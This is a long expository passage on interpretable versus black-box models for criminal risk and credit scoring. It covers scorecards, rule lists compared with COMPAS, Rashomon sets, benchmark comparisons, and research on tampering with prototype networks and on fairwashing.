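A total score of 0 means an estimated risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. A hypothetical man who is 22 and has two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2. If one of those arrests turned out to be someone else's, he would score 1 and his estimated risk would fall to 50%.

Developers could fit an ordinary weighted sum and round the weights, but this often works badly. If three items each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns them all into zero, even though someone with all three should get more than a point. RiskSLIM instead searches directly for whole-number points b between −10 and 10 that minimize

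(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + λ × (number of items with nonzero points)

where the sum runs over the n training cases, and y is 1 for people who were arrested and −1 for the rest. The first term penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. With 20 possible items there are 21²⁰ scorecards, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

The program makes the search manageable by replacing the curved first term with flat surfaces that never lie above it. It solves this easier problem and adds another surface whenever the solution consists of whole numbers, which improves the approximation near that solution. If the solution gives an item 1.5 points, the program splits the problem in two, one part allowing at most 1 point for that item and the other at least 2. With a moderate number of items, this takes a few minutes, whereas one of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand.

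In a generalized additive model, curves replace the fixed points:

score = g₁(age) + g₂(prior arrests) + …

A straight line would make predicted risk change as much between ages 20 and 30 as between 50 and 60. Rudin knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model for which that would be appropriate. The risk of rearrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off. Developers often train the model by starting with flat curves and adjusting them one at a time, each time reducing the error that the other curves leave. They can also divide each feature into ranges, give each range its own points, and use methods like those for scorecards.

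Additive models can't represent a pattern like model A's, in which the effect of one feature depends on another, unless the developer adds a term for that pair. But they are flexible enough for many tables of data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model that people could read as a whole, and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest data.

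### A three-rule list beside COMPAS

CORELS produced this list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years.

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
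4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose the invented man, aged 22, is now a defendant and has two prior offenses. The first rule does not apply because he is over 20. The second does, so the list predicts arrest and the remaining rules don't matter. He can see that his sex played no part and that the list ignores his job and family. He can also see that the number of priors is worth checking. If the court has recorded one offense too many, correcting the record would change the prediction to no arrest, because none of the first three rules would apply.

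A defendant's lawyer can find faults in the list by reading it, without running any queries. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record, which invites a complaint of sex discrimination. It also predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with two prior offenses, then predicts arrest once she turns 21. That change is a side effect of keeping the list short and would be hard to defend as a theory of crime.

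Despite such oddities, Angelino and colleagues found that rule lists like this one were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County records. Both are right about two-thirds of the time. Rudin adds that they have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica released the COMPAS records with an analysis that accused COMPAS of racial bias. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the accusation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. COMPAS's own documentation describes a straight line, but when Rudin and her colleagues plotted the scores against age, the lowest scores followed a bent one, falling by about 0.056 points a year until age 33, 0.032 until 50, and 0.021 after that. Once they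 subtracted this curve, what remained of the scores did not have to depend on race.

Their reconstruction is also uncertain. They lacked all 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the reconstruction. The formula would settle the question, but Northpointe keeps it secret. A defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged that secrecy in the Wisconsin courts.

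The accuracy comparison also has weaknesses. CORELS learned its list from Broward County records, and its developers tested their lists on other records from the same source. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and theory, so the comparison favored the rule list. COMPAS also gives a score from 1 to 10, so researchers have to choose a cut-off before they can compare it with a list that only predicts yes or no.

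Each COMPAS recidivism score uses 26 questionnaire items plus two ages, according to the documentation that Rudin and colleagues summarize. The 137 variables that critics often mention are the whole questionnaire, so the contrast in size with interpretable models is smaller than it looks. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 25% among those 28 inputs, compared with 75% among all 137.

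Rudin says that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it. A simple model that matches its accuracy therefore shows that courts can get equally good predictions without secrecy, but not that simple models can match complicated ones. Angelino and colleagues gave better evidence for that when they found that their rule lists were as accurate as random forests on these data.

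### Interpretable networks for images

A scorecard can't be built from pixels, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin describes neural networks that Chen, Li and colleagues adapted to classify images by comparing them with examples. During training, the network selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the typical head or feathers of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights, and adds them up to get a score for each species. These similarities and weights are the calculation that produces the score, not a post-hoc explanation of it. According to Rudin, these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, but harder to train.

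A person can read only the last part of that calculation. Ordinary network layers, which nobody can follow, determine how similar two image parts are, and researchers have shown that attackers can exploit this.

The first part of a concept-bottleneck network estimates concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing color and beak shape, and the second part uses only those estimates to identify the bird. To train the first part, developers need images in which people have labeled the concepts. A user who sees that the network has mistaken a brown wing for a gray one can correct the estimate and rerun the second part, much as an applicant might correct a credit file. But the first part is still a black box, and its estimates may contain information about the image that their names do not suggest. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists separating networks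 into named concepts among ten open technical challenges.

### The set of good models

Rudin argues that three rules can compete with a random forest because many datasets allow a large number of models with about the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

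Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of good models as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is a class of models, such as all decision trees with at most seven levels, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest error. If the best tree gets 30% of cases wrong and θ is 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 35% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

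Each model can be treated as a point, with similar models close together, so that the good models form a region. If every good model has a simple model within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ inside the region contains a simple model, and ten non-overlapping balls contain at least ten. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which also requires that a small change in a model can cause only a small change in its error.

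The argument depends on how well simple models are spread among the complicated ones. Semenova and colleagues illustrate it by treating the simple models as a random sample of the whole class. If the Rashomon ratio is r, the chance that m random simple models include at least one good one is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

With a ratio of 1%, about 460 simple models give a 99% chance that at least one is accurate. But the largest ratios Semenova and colleagues measured on real data were around 10⁻³⁹, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to give the same chance. Real scorecards and short trees are not a random sample and might be spread much more evenly. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

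Their main evidence comes from 38 public datasets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees with seven levels. On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five kinds performed within about five percentage points of one another. The five sometimes performed alike even when the ratio was small. But a lender might not consider two models equally good if one makes five more mistakes per hundred applicants.

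### How noise favors simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer a four-step explanation of why Rashomon ratios are often large. Noise here means randomness in the outcomes. For example, no model can determine from a credit file whether a borrower will fall ill next year.

First, noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and noise then reverses 20% of the outcomes at random. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

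Second, greater variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. For good models, the main term in the paper's limit on the gap between the two is

√( (2σ²/n) × log(N/δ) )

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, N is the number of good models, n is the number of training cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. If N stays the same, the noise in the example increases this term by about 46%, and the lender would need more than twice as many records to undo the increase.

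Third, analysts notice the gap when they test their models on held-out data and switch to simpler ones. The researchers simulated this with CART on four datasets and found that the best number of tree levels fell as they added noise.

Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complicated one. Adding a level to a decision tree creates many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers proved this for trees under certain conditions and observed the same pattern in trees and linear models across 19 datasets. The analyst is therefore searching a class where good models are relatively common, and may find an even simpler one among them.

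They also tested the effect of noise without changing the class of models. When they randomly reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees with at most four levels rose on average. These trees' predictions also became more varied on most of the datasets, though not on FICO's credit data, perhaps because that data was already very noisy.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a good simple model exists for any particular lender. The researchers say that most of the support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments, not tight mathematical bounds. In the formula, the gap also shrinks as the number of records grows. A bank with millions of past loans can train a complicated model with less risk of fitting noise, so the case for simplicity is weaker for the bank than for a small county court.

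The argument is weaker still when there is little noise. For example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that complicated neural networks dominate in image recognition and language. For noisy tabular data, she cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley reported in 2001 that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this the norm, although Breiman dismissed it as an exception.

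### Who chooses among the good models

Researchers can now list every good decision tree in some classes. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to compute such lists, tested on COMPAS records and other data. A regulator could search such a list for a model that is as accurate as the lender's but treats some group better.

A large set of good models also makes any single one harder to justify, whether it is a black box or a published scorecard. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a way to restrict the set during training.

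Rudin sees an advantage in a large set of accurate models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But when interests conflict, the lender or the court makes that choice, and the person it affects may prefer a different model. Rudin describes sex as an optional feature of the three-rule list, so a 19-year-old man with no record would have good reason to ask for a version without it.

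## Accuracy comparisons between interpretable and black-box models

Noise helps explain why accurate simple models often exist, but a lender can find out whether one exists for its own records only by testing models on them. Researchers have run many such tests on public data, but their results conflict, partly because they set up the tests differently.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every program for training models has settings, such as how deep a tree may grow, and the best values vary between datasets. A fair comparison therefore includes a similar search for good settings for each kind of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an unequal search may have changed which model performed better. The developers of IGANN, which fits the curves of an additive model with small neural networks, had reported that it could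 outperform another additive model, the explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues often found the reverse. They attribute the earlier result to the developers' settings, which kept the explainable boosting machine from using terms for pairs of features.

Companies have a similar incentive. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), which evaluates the company's own model, reports a 100% win rate against XGBoost on small and medium classification datasets. Both models ran with default settings, although serious users of XGBoost tune it. The 100% figure therefore comes from an easier comparison, but the company's model also beat tuned tree-based models in the same report.

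The models also need the same features. If a black box gets a hundred features and a scorecard gets five, the test partly measures the value of the other 95. Researchers must also score the models on held-out cases, which they used neither to train the models nor to choose their settings. They usually do this by cross-validation, dividing the records into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. *TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected from 1,053. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, *TabArena* adds an inner round of splits and combines several settings of each model, because a single setting can understate how well a model can perform.

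Someone also has to state what each kind of mistake costs. Many comparisons avoid this by reporting the AUC, short for "area under the curve". In lending, it is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid, with ties counting as half:

AUC = Pr(risk of defaulter > risk of repayer) + ½ × Pr(risks are equal)

Suppose a model gives risks of 20% and 40% to two people who default, and 10%, 15% and 30% to three who repay. There are six ways to pair someone who defaults with someone who repays, and the model gives the defaulter the higher risk in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

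The AUC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models across datasets. For the same reason, a lender can't use it to work out how many people it would wrongly refuse with each model. The AUC also doesn't depend on the size of the estimates, so halving everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged.

### Interpretable models compared with one another

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest comparison of interpretable models so far. They used 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and tried up to 50 settings for each model in each round of cross-validation. They count 16 methods, though four appear twice because they can predict both numbers and categories.

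The models had a clear ranking on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number. The explainable boosting machine came first, and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN and a polynomial formula came next. Linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbors (which predicts from the most similar past cases) came last. When the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data, the leaders mostly kept their places, but the polynomial formula and the decision trees fell in the ranking.

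The other 79 datasets involved yes-or-no predictions, the kind that lending and bail decisions usually depend on. The researchers measured performance on these with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). The explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead, and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, was clearly behind. The other models' scores overlapped too much to rank them. The best-performing model changed from one dataset to the next, and the researchers could not reliably predict it from a dataset's size, balance or other properties.

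The properties of the data were more useful for predicting numbers. The table gives the clearest patterns for both tasks.

| Task and data | Relatively strong | Relatively weak |
|---|---|---|
| Number, curved relationships | Symbolic regression | Linear models |
| Number, nearly straight-line relationships | Linear models | Trees, nearest neighbors |
| Number, few records for the number of features | Lasso (a linear model that drops weak features) | Nearest neighbors |
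| Number, small datasets | Symbolic regression | |
| Yes or no, one feature separates the groups well | Logistic regression | Ordinary decision trees |

Rudin complains that people judge decision trees by CART, an outdated program. The study also tested GOSDT, a newer program that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than those from the standard software but slightly less accurate on average, and they took about a hundred times as long to train. These results suggest that better search makes trees easier to read but not more accurate.

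Billa and colleagues define "interpretable" broadly enough to include both logistic regression and nearest-neighbors models. An applicant could recalculate a logistic regression's prediction from her own data, but to recalculate a nearest-neighbors prediction she would need other customers' files. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing an interpretable one.

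### Interpretable models against black boxes

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a new generation of additive models. Billa and colleagues consider the results strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although the study covered a narrower set of datasets. Among the additive models, the explainable boosting machine and IGANN best combined accuracy and interpretability. That finding depends partly on how the study scored interpretability. Its criteria ranked decision trees low, which Billa and colleagues find counterintuitive.

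The best-known example of an interpretable model matching black boxes is still the additive model that Rudin's team entered in the 2018 FICO contest. In a 2019 essay about the contest, Rudin and Radin ask why people use black boxes when they don't need to. Rudin and colleagues cite the essay for the point that explaining a black box can give it unnecessary authority. The contest is limited evidence about accuracy, though, because it covered one noisy credit dataset and took place before the pretrained models described below existed.

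The gap varies widely between datasets. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost on seven datasets. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the categories, for five of them.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income in census records | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
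| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The better of the two readable models comes within 0.03 of XGBoost on the first three tasks but trails it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the last two. This pattern fits the argument that simple models compete best on noisy data, since terrain largely determines what kind of forest grows on it, leaving little noise in that task. The results also show that a large gap can occur in tabular data as well as in photographs. An additive model might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison did not include one.

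### Pretrained models on credit data

The strongest evidence for black boxes in lending comes from a new kind of model. Developers of a pretrained tabular model train one large neural network on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. For each artificial table, a program invents a random process that links features to outcomes, generates cases from it, and hides some of the outcomes. The network learns to fill them in from the cases it can see. A lender then gives the finished network its past loans and their outcomes, D, along with a new applicant's features, x, and the network estimates

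Pr(default | x, D)

in a single pass, without any further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on the latest model from Prior Labs, describes a version that can take in a million past cases.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, 12 public and two proprietary. They used five-fold cross-validation and tried 20 settings for each tunable conventional model. They did not tune the pretrained models, so any unfairness in the tuning put those models at a disadvantage. They also checked whether the pretrained models could have seen the test data during pretraining. Most had trained only on artificial tables. The few that had used real tables did not rank near the top, and their training data overlapped little with the test data.

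| Model | Kind | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained network | 0.764 |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained network | 0.760 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | Readable formula | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbors | Comparison with past cases | 0.714 |
| Naive Bayes | Readable formula | 0.686 |

TabPFN-3 scored higher than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets and higher than logistic regression on all 14, but its lead over CatBoost was small. Baesens and colleagues treated scores within 0.01 of each other as practically equal. Their statistical analysis gave a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 was better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two were practically equal. The evidence that TabPFN-3 was better than logistic regression was stronger, with a probability of 87%.

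The comparison by Baesens and colleagues is good evidence that some models are more accurate than logistic regression for credit scoring. It is weaker evidence about interpretable models in general, because it included no additive model, optimized scorecard, rule list or small decision tree. An additive model could have captured curved effects that logistic regression misses. In their literature review, Baesens and colleagues also cite several studies in which interpretable models lost little accuracy.

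For datasets with more than 99 features, the researchers combined the features into at most 99 weighted mixtures before training. This affected as many as three of the 14 datasets. It treated all the models alike, but an applicant can't read a logistic regression formula based on mixtures of hundreds of features, so the logistic regression scores on those datasets don't measure the accuracy of a readable model.

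The accuracy gap depends on how much information the lender has. In further tests, Baesens and colleagues reduced the number of records and then the share of loan defaults, keeping every model on its standard settings.

| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 records | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

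The pretrained model's accuracy advantage over CatBoost grows when there are few records or few defaults, because pretraining supplies patterns that the lender's data can't. Logistic regression is nearly as accurate as CatBoost at 750 records and more accurate when defaults are very rare. So a small lender that considers only conventional models loses little accuracy by using a readable formula, but pretraining gives it a new reason to consider a black box.

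Pretrained models are not always the most accurate. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares models on eight medical datasets, and XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759). TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 of Baesens and colleagues' datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. The AUC does not measure this kind of error. A bank can correct it by rescaling the estimates, but one that relied on the raw figures could set aside too little money for losses.

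### The gap per thousand applicants

TabPFN-3 has an AUC of 0.764 and logistic regression has 0.715, so out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, TabPFN-3 ranks about 50 more correctly. A lender needs a threshold to turn a model's predictions into decisions. Baesens and colleagues chose each model's threshold by maximizing its F1 score on separate validation data, and they report the resulting accuracy and recall.

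Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender that refuses everyone above that threshold. Assume that 221 of them would default, the average rate in the 14 datasets, and that each model performs at its average level.

| Model | Approved but would default | Refused but would repay | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 72 | 201 | 273 |
| CatBoost | 76 | 211 | 287 |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 256 | 334 |

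Logistic regression makes 61 more mistakes than TabPFN-3. Six of these are loans that are not repaid, and the other 55 are refusals of people who would have repaid. CatBoost makes 14 more mistakes than TabPFN-3. These figures are rough because they combine averages from very different datasets. Using average precision instead of accuracy, logistic regression's extra wrongful refusals come to 62 instead of 55.

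The total number of mistakes is a poor guide on its own. A lender that approved all 1,000 people would make 221 mistakes, fewer than with any of the models, but all of them would be bad loans. If a lost customer costs one unit and a bad loan costs five, approving everyone costs 1,105 units, compared with 646 for logistic regression, 591 for CatBoost and 561 for TabPFN-3. A lender with those costs would also move each model's threshold, which would change how the mistakes divide between bad loans and wrongful refusals.

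The people in these records are more accurately described as applicants whom an earlier process had already accepted, because lenders only learn whether someone repays if they grant the loan. The models could make mistakes more or less often about the people that process rejected. Baesens and colleagues also split the records without reserving the latest loans for testing, and they recommend that future studies test models on later periods and at other institutions.

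### Images, text and attempts at readable networks

Interpretable models have no comparable record on photographs and free text. Baesens and colleagues describe deep neural networks as the uncontested state of the art in both fields. This affects lending too, because researchers have used written material to predict whether small businesses will default. A scorecard can use such material only after it has been turned into named features, either by a person or by a black box, as in a concept-bottleneck network.

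People can't follow a modern language model's calculation the way they can follow a scorecard's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, mentioned earlier, tries to make language models interpretable by restricting which models training can produce. A more common approach leaves the language model unchanged and analyzes its internal signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the signals as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then use a language model to describe what each feature responds to. These descriptions are post-hoc explanations because the original model doesn't calculate its answer from this list.

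Elhadri and colleagues designed XNNTab to make a neural network's predictions from tabular data interpretable. It adds a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary trained network and calculates each prediction as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features alone. The software names each feature by searching for a rule that describes the training cases that activate it most, such as "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education". On the German credit records, XNNTab scored 0.700, about the same as logistic regression. On the forest cover data, it scored 0.878, compared with 0.844 for the best interpretable model and 0.942 for XGBoost.

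The weighted sum is readable, but the features in it are less so. A decision on the German credit records uses 19 active features on average, and one on forest cover uses 115. The rule about age and education describes only 61% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and some features have no rule. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete. An applicant therefore could not recalculate her score from the rules, but she could with a logistic regression, which is equally accurate on credit data.

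Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built a pretrained model called ShapPFN whose output is a base value plus one contribution for each feature:

score = base + c₁(x) + c₂(x) + …

On 45 datasets, ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, compared with 0.872 for TabPFN v2, an earlier pretrained model, and 0.714 for a single decision tree. ShapPFN's formula resembles that of a generalized additive model, but a large network calculates each contribution from all of an applicant's features, so the applicant can't look up how a higher income would change the prediction. The developers trained the contributions to match SHAP shares, and the match is close. ShapPFN therefore produces SHAP explanations very quickly, but they have the same limits as other SHAP explanations.

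Pretrained models may be simpler to describe than their size suggests. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFN v2 behaves much as if it took a vote among past cases, giving more weight to those it treats as similar to the new one. TabICLv2 behaves as if it calculated an average case for each outcome and chose the nearest. Replacing the models' own final steps with these rules reduced TabPFN v2's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4% and TabICLv2's from 86.4% to 85.4%. A lender could use the voting rule to tell an applicant which past customers counted most against her. She still couldn't check why they counted as similar to her, because the network learned its measure of similarity in pretraining.

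Prior Labs also offers a program that converts its pretrained model into a smaller one fitted to a single dataset. It suggests this for organizations that can't adopt a new kind of model because of regulation or a need for interpretability. The smaller model can be a neural network or a tree ensemble. Both are still black boxes, but Prior Labs says the program could easily support other kinds. An additive model or a short tree produced this way might keep some of the benefit of pretraining in a form that an applicant could read.

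### When the trade-off is real

The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model is the difference between the best black box and the best interpretable model, and few studies test both. The difference is clearly large for images and language, and it can be large for tabular data with little noise. Short rule lists matched random forests on the Broward County arrest records, so using them there sacrificed no accuracy. In lending, the loss could be as high as 61 extra mistakes per thousand decisions, based on logistic regression, but a good additive model might reduce it to a fraction of that. This uncertainty supports Rudin's demand for a serious attempt at an interpretable model first.

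Whatever the size of the accuracy gap, it affects both the lender and applicants. The lender loses money on bad loans and some profit on the customers it wrongly refuses, who go without credit or borrow elsewhere on worse terms. In the example, 55 people who would have repaid get loans under TabPFN-3 but not under logistic regression, so the black box benefits some applicants as well as the lender. But 350 people are refused under it, including 201 who would have repaid, and none of them can recalculate their score.

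Those 55 loans give a rough measure of how useful a readable formula would have to be. Logistic regression wrongly refuses 256 people, and more than 55 of them would have to use the formula to find a mistake and get the refusal reversed before it wrongly refused fewer people than TabPFN-3. That is more than one in five, which seems a lot to expect, since most of them probably have accurate files that resemble those of people who default. If an additive model did as well as CatBoost, 11 of its 211 wrongly refused applicants would have to succeed, or about one in twenty. Both estimates assume that nobody successfully challenges TabPFN-3's refusals, although an applicant can correct a wrong fact in her file without seeing the model.

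## How interpretable models hold up against manipulation

A readable formula can help an applicant find a mistake only if the lender uses that formula and the formula's features mean what their names suggest. A lender that expects complaints has reason to undermine both conditions. This is easiest with models that researchers call interpretable even though people can read only the final step.

### Bird species and car headlights

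In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained three versions of ProtoViT to identify bird species. ProtoViT, like the prototype networks described earlier, compares parts of an image with stored prototypes. The researchers then replaced the prototypes with parts of photographs of other birds, or of cars. The table shows the share of birds each version identified correctly.

| Version | Original prototypes | Birds of other species | Cars |
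|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With car prototypes, the two larger versions lost less than three percentage points, but the reasons they displayed became absurd. One network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Black wings matched black car doors, and blue birds matched blue cars.

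These displays were accurate, since the network did compare the eye with the headlight. But it compared lists of numbers that its earlier layers calculated, and images that look nothing alike to a person can produce similar lists. When a prototype does look like the image, people tend to assume that the network relies on the resemblance they see. Nobody would accept a headlight as a reason, but a layperson could easily miss that a prototype shows the wrong species of bird.

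Baniecki and Biecek also tampered with PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that a small patch in the corner of a medical image would reverse the diagnosis. The networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the patch from changing the displayed reasons, and it reversed between 75% and 91% of diagnoses, depending on the network and the dataset. In another, they let the reasons change too, so that a network could highlight convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis, and the patch reversed between 78% and 97%. The most easily manipulated network's accuracy on ordinary skin photographs hardly changed.

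The disguise sometimes failed, and the network highlighted the patch itself. But inspecting the prototypes beforehand could not have revealed the tampering, because the images they came from contained no patches. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when an image is unlike its training data, but the medical networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

Such tampering requires full access to the network and its training, which a provider already has but an outsider would struggle to get. Baniecki and Biecek see no reason to trust prototype networks more than ordinary black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

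Baniecki and Biecek consider concept-bottleneck networks safer, because a provider can't swap named concepts for car parts, and a user can compare each concept with the image. But they did not test this. They also wrote that no research existed on hidden triggers in such networks, although *CAT* (2024) had already demonstrated some. According to *CAT*, producing an image that sets off the trigger remains a major difficulty. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defense.

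### Why a readable last step is not enough

Both kinds of network finish with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(x) + …

A scorecard has the same form, but its p₁(x) might be the number of prior arrests, which a defendant can prove should be two instead of three. In a prototype network, p₁(x) is a similarity calculated with millions of weights, and no document could prove that the similarity between the eye and the headlight should have been 2.9. Rudin and colleagues call a model fully interpretable only if people can understand its whole calculation, and they generally prefer such models for tabular data.

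Named concepts are easier to check, but their values may also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that where leakage occurs, nobody can read a value simply as the probability that the concept is present. Suppose a lender's network reads applicants' letters and estimates how likely each applicant is to have a steady job. If, among applicants with steady jobs, it returned about 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, the final formula would favor men even though it mentions only jobs. An examiner could detect this by comparing the estimates with applicants' real employment, but not by reading the formula.

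*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores for leakage, one for the extra information that concepts carry about the final answer and one for the extra information they carry about each other. The paper reports that concept embedding models, which describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, leak in both ways.

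### What a provider can still choose

A scorecard or short rule list built from plain facts avoids these problems, but the provider can still get the results it wants in several ways.

Many models may be about equally accurate, and the provider chooses among them. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) presents techniques for finding the fairest one, such as the one with the most equal approval rates across groups. A lender could use a similar search to find the model that best suits its own interests.

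If the lender publishes the scorecard it chose, an examiner can see every feature and its points, and can ask why a different scorecard would not suffice. She still needs the data to find the alternatives. With post-hoc explanations, she may not even be able to tell which model the lender chose. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) shows that some existing measures of explanation quality favor the same explanation for models that predict alike but work differently. The paper proposes a measure that avoids this problem and that detected deliberately misleading explanations in its experiment.

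**Using stand-ins for race or sex.** A formula can leave out ethnicity and still treat ethnic groups differently. Suppose a scorecard gives two points to anyone who has lived at the same address for five years, and 80% of one ethnic group qualify but only 30% of another. The first group averages 1.6 points and the second 0.6. Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the arrest data her team has used, so the three-rule list from Broward County could have this problem too.

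An examiner can see the address item in the published scorecard and use population figures to work out the difference it makes. She can also ask how much accuracy the lender would lose by dropping the item. An applicant who received only a counterfactual about her savings would not learn that her address counted.

A readable formula can include the output of a system that outsiders can't inspect. The Lending Club loans described earlier came with FICO scores, whose formula is proprietary. Similarly, a scorecard might subtract four points from anyone whose fraud score, calculated by another company, is above 700. An applicant could see that she lost four points but couldn't check whether her fraud score was justified.

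The card does show the most points that the fraud score can deduct. An applicant who fell six points short knows that the fraud score did not decide her case, and an examiner knows which outside system to investigate. A SHAP share would show how far the fraud score moved one applicant from the average, but not this limit. If the maximum deduction were 20 points, the fraud score could decide almost every case, and publishing the rest of the card would achieve little.

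A provider can publish one model and run another. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examines interpretable models that closely match a black box, for instance by giving the same output for at least 95% of people. If one of them looks much fairer than the black box, the provider can present it as an explanation of the black box.

A stand-in model can closely match a black box's decisions and still hide a gap in approval rates between groups. If 500 men and 500 women apply, the black box might approve 350 of the men and 300 of the women. A stand-in that approves the same people and 50 more women would agree with the black box on 95% of applicants, yet approve men and women at the same rate.

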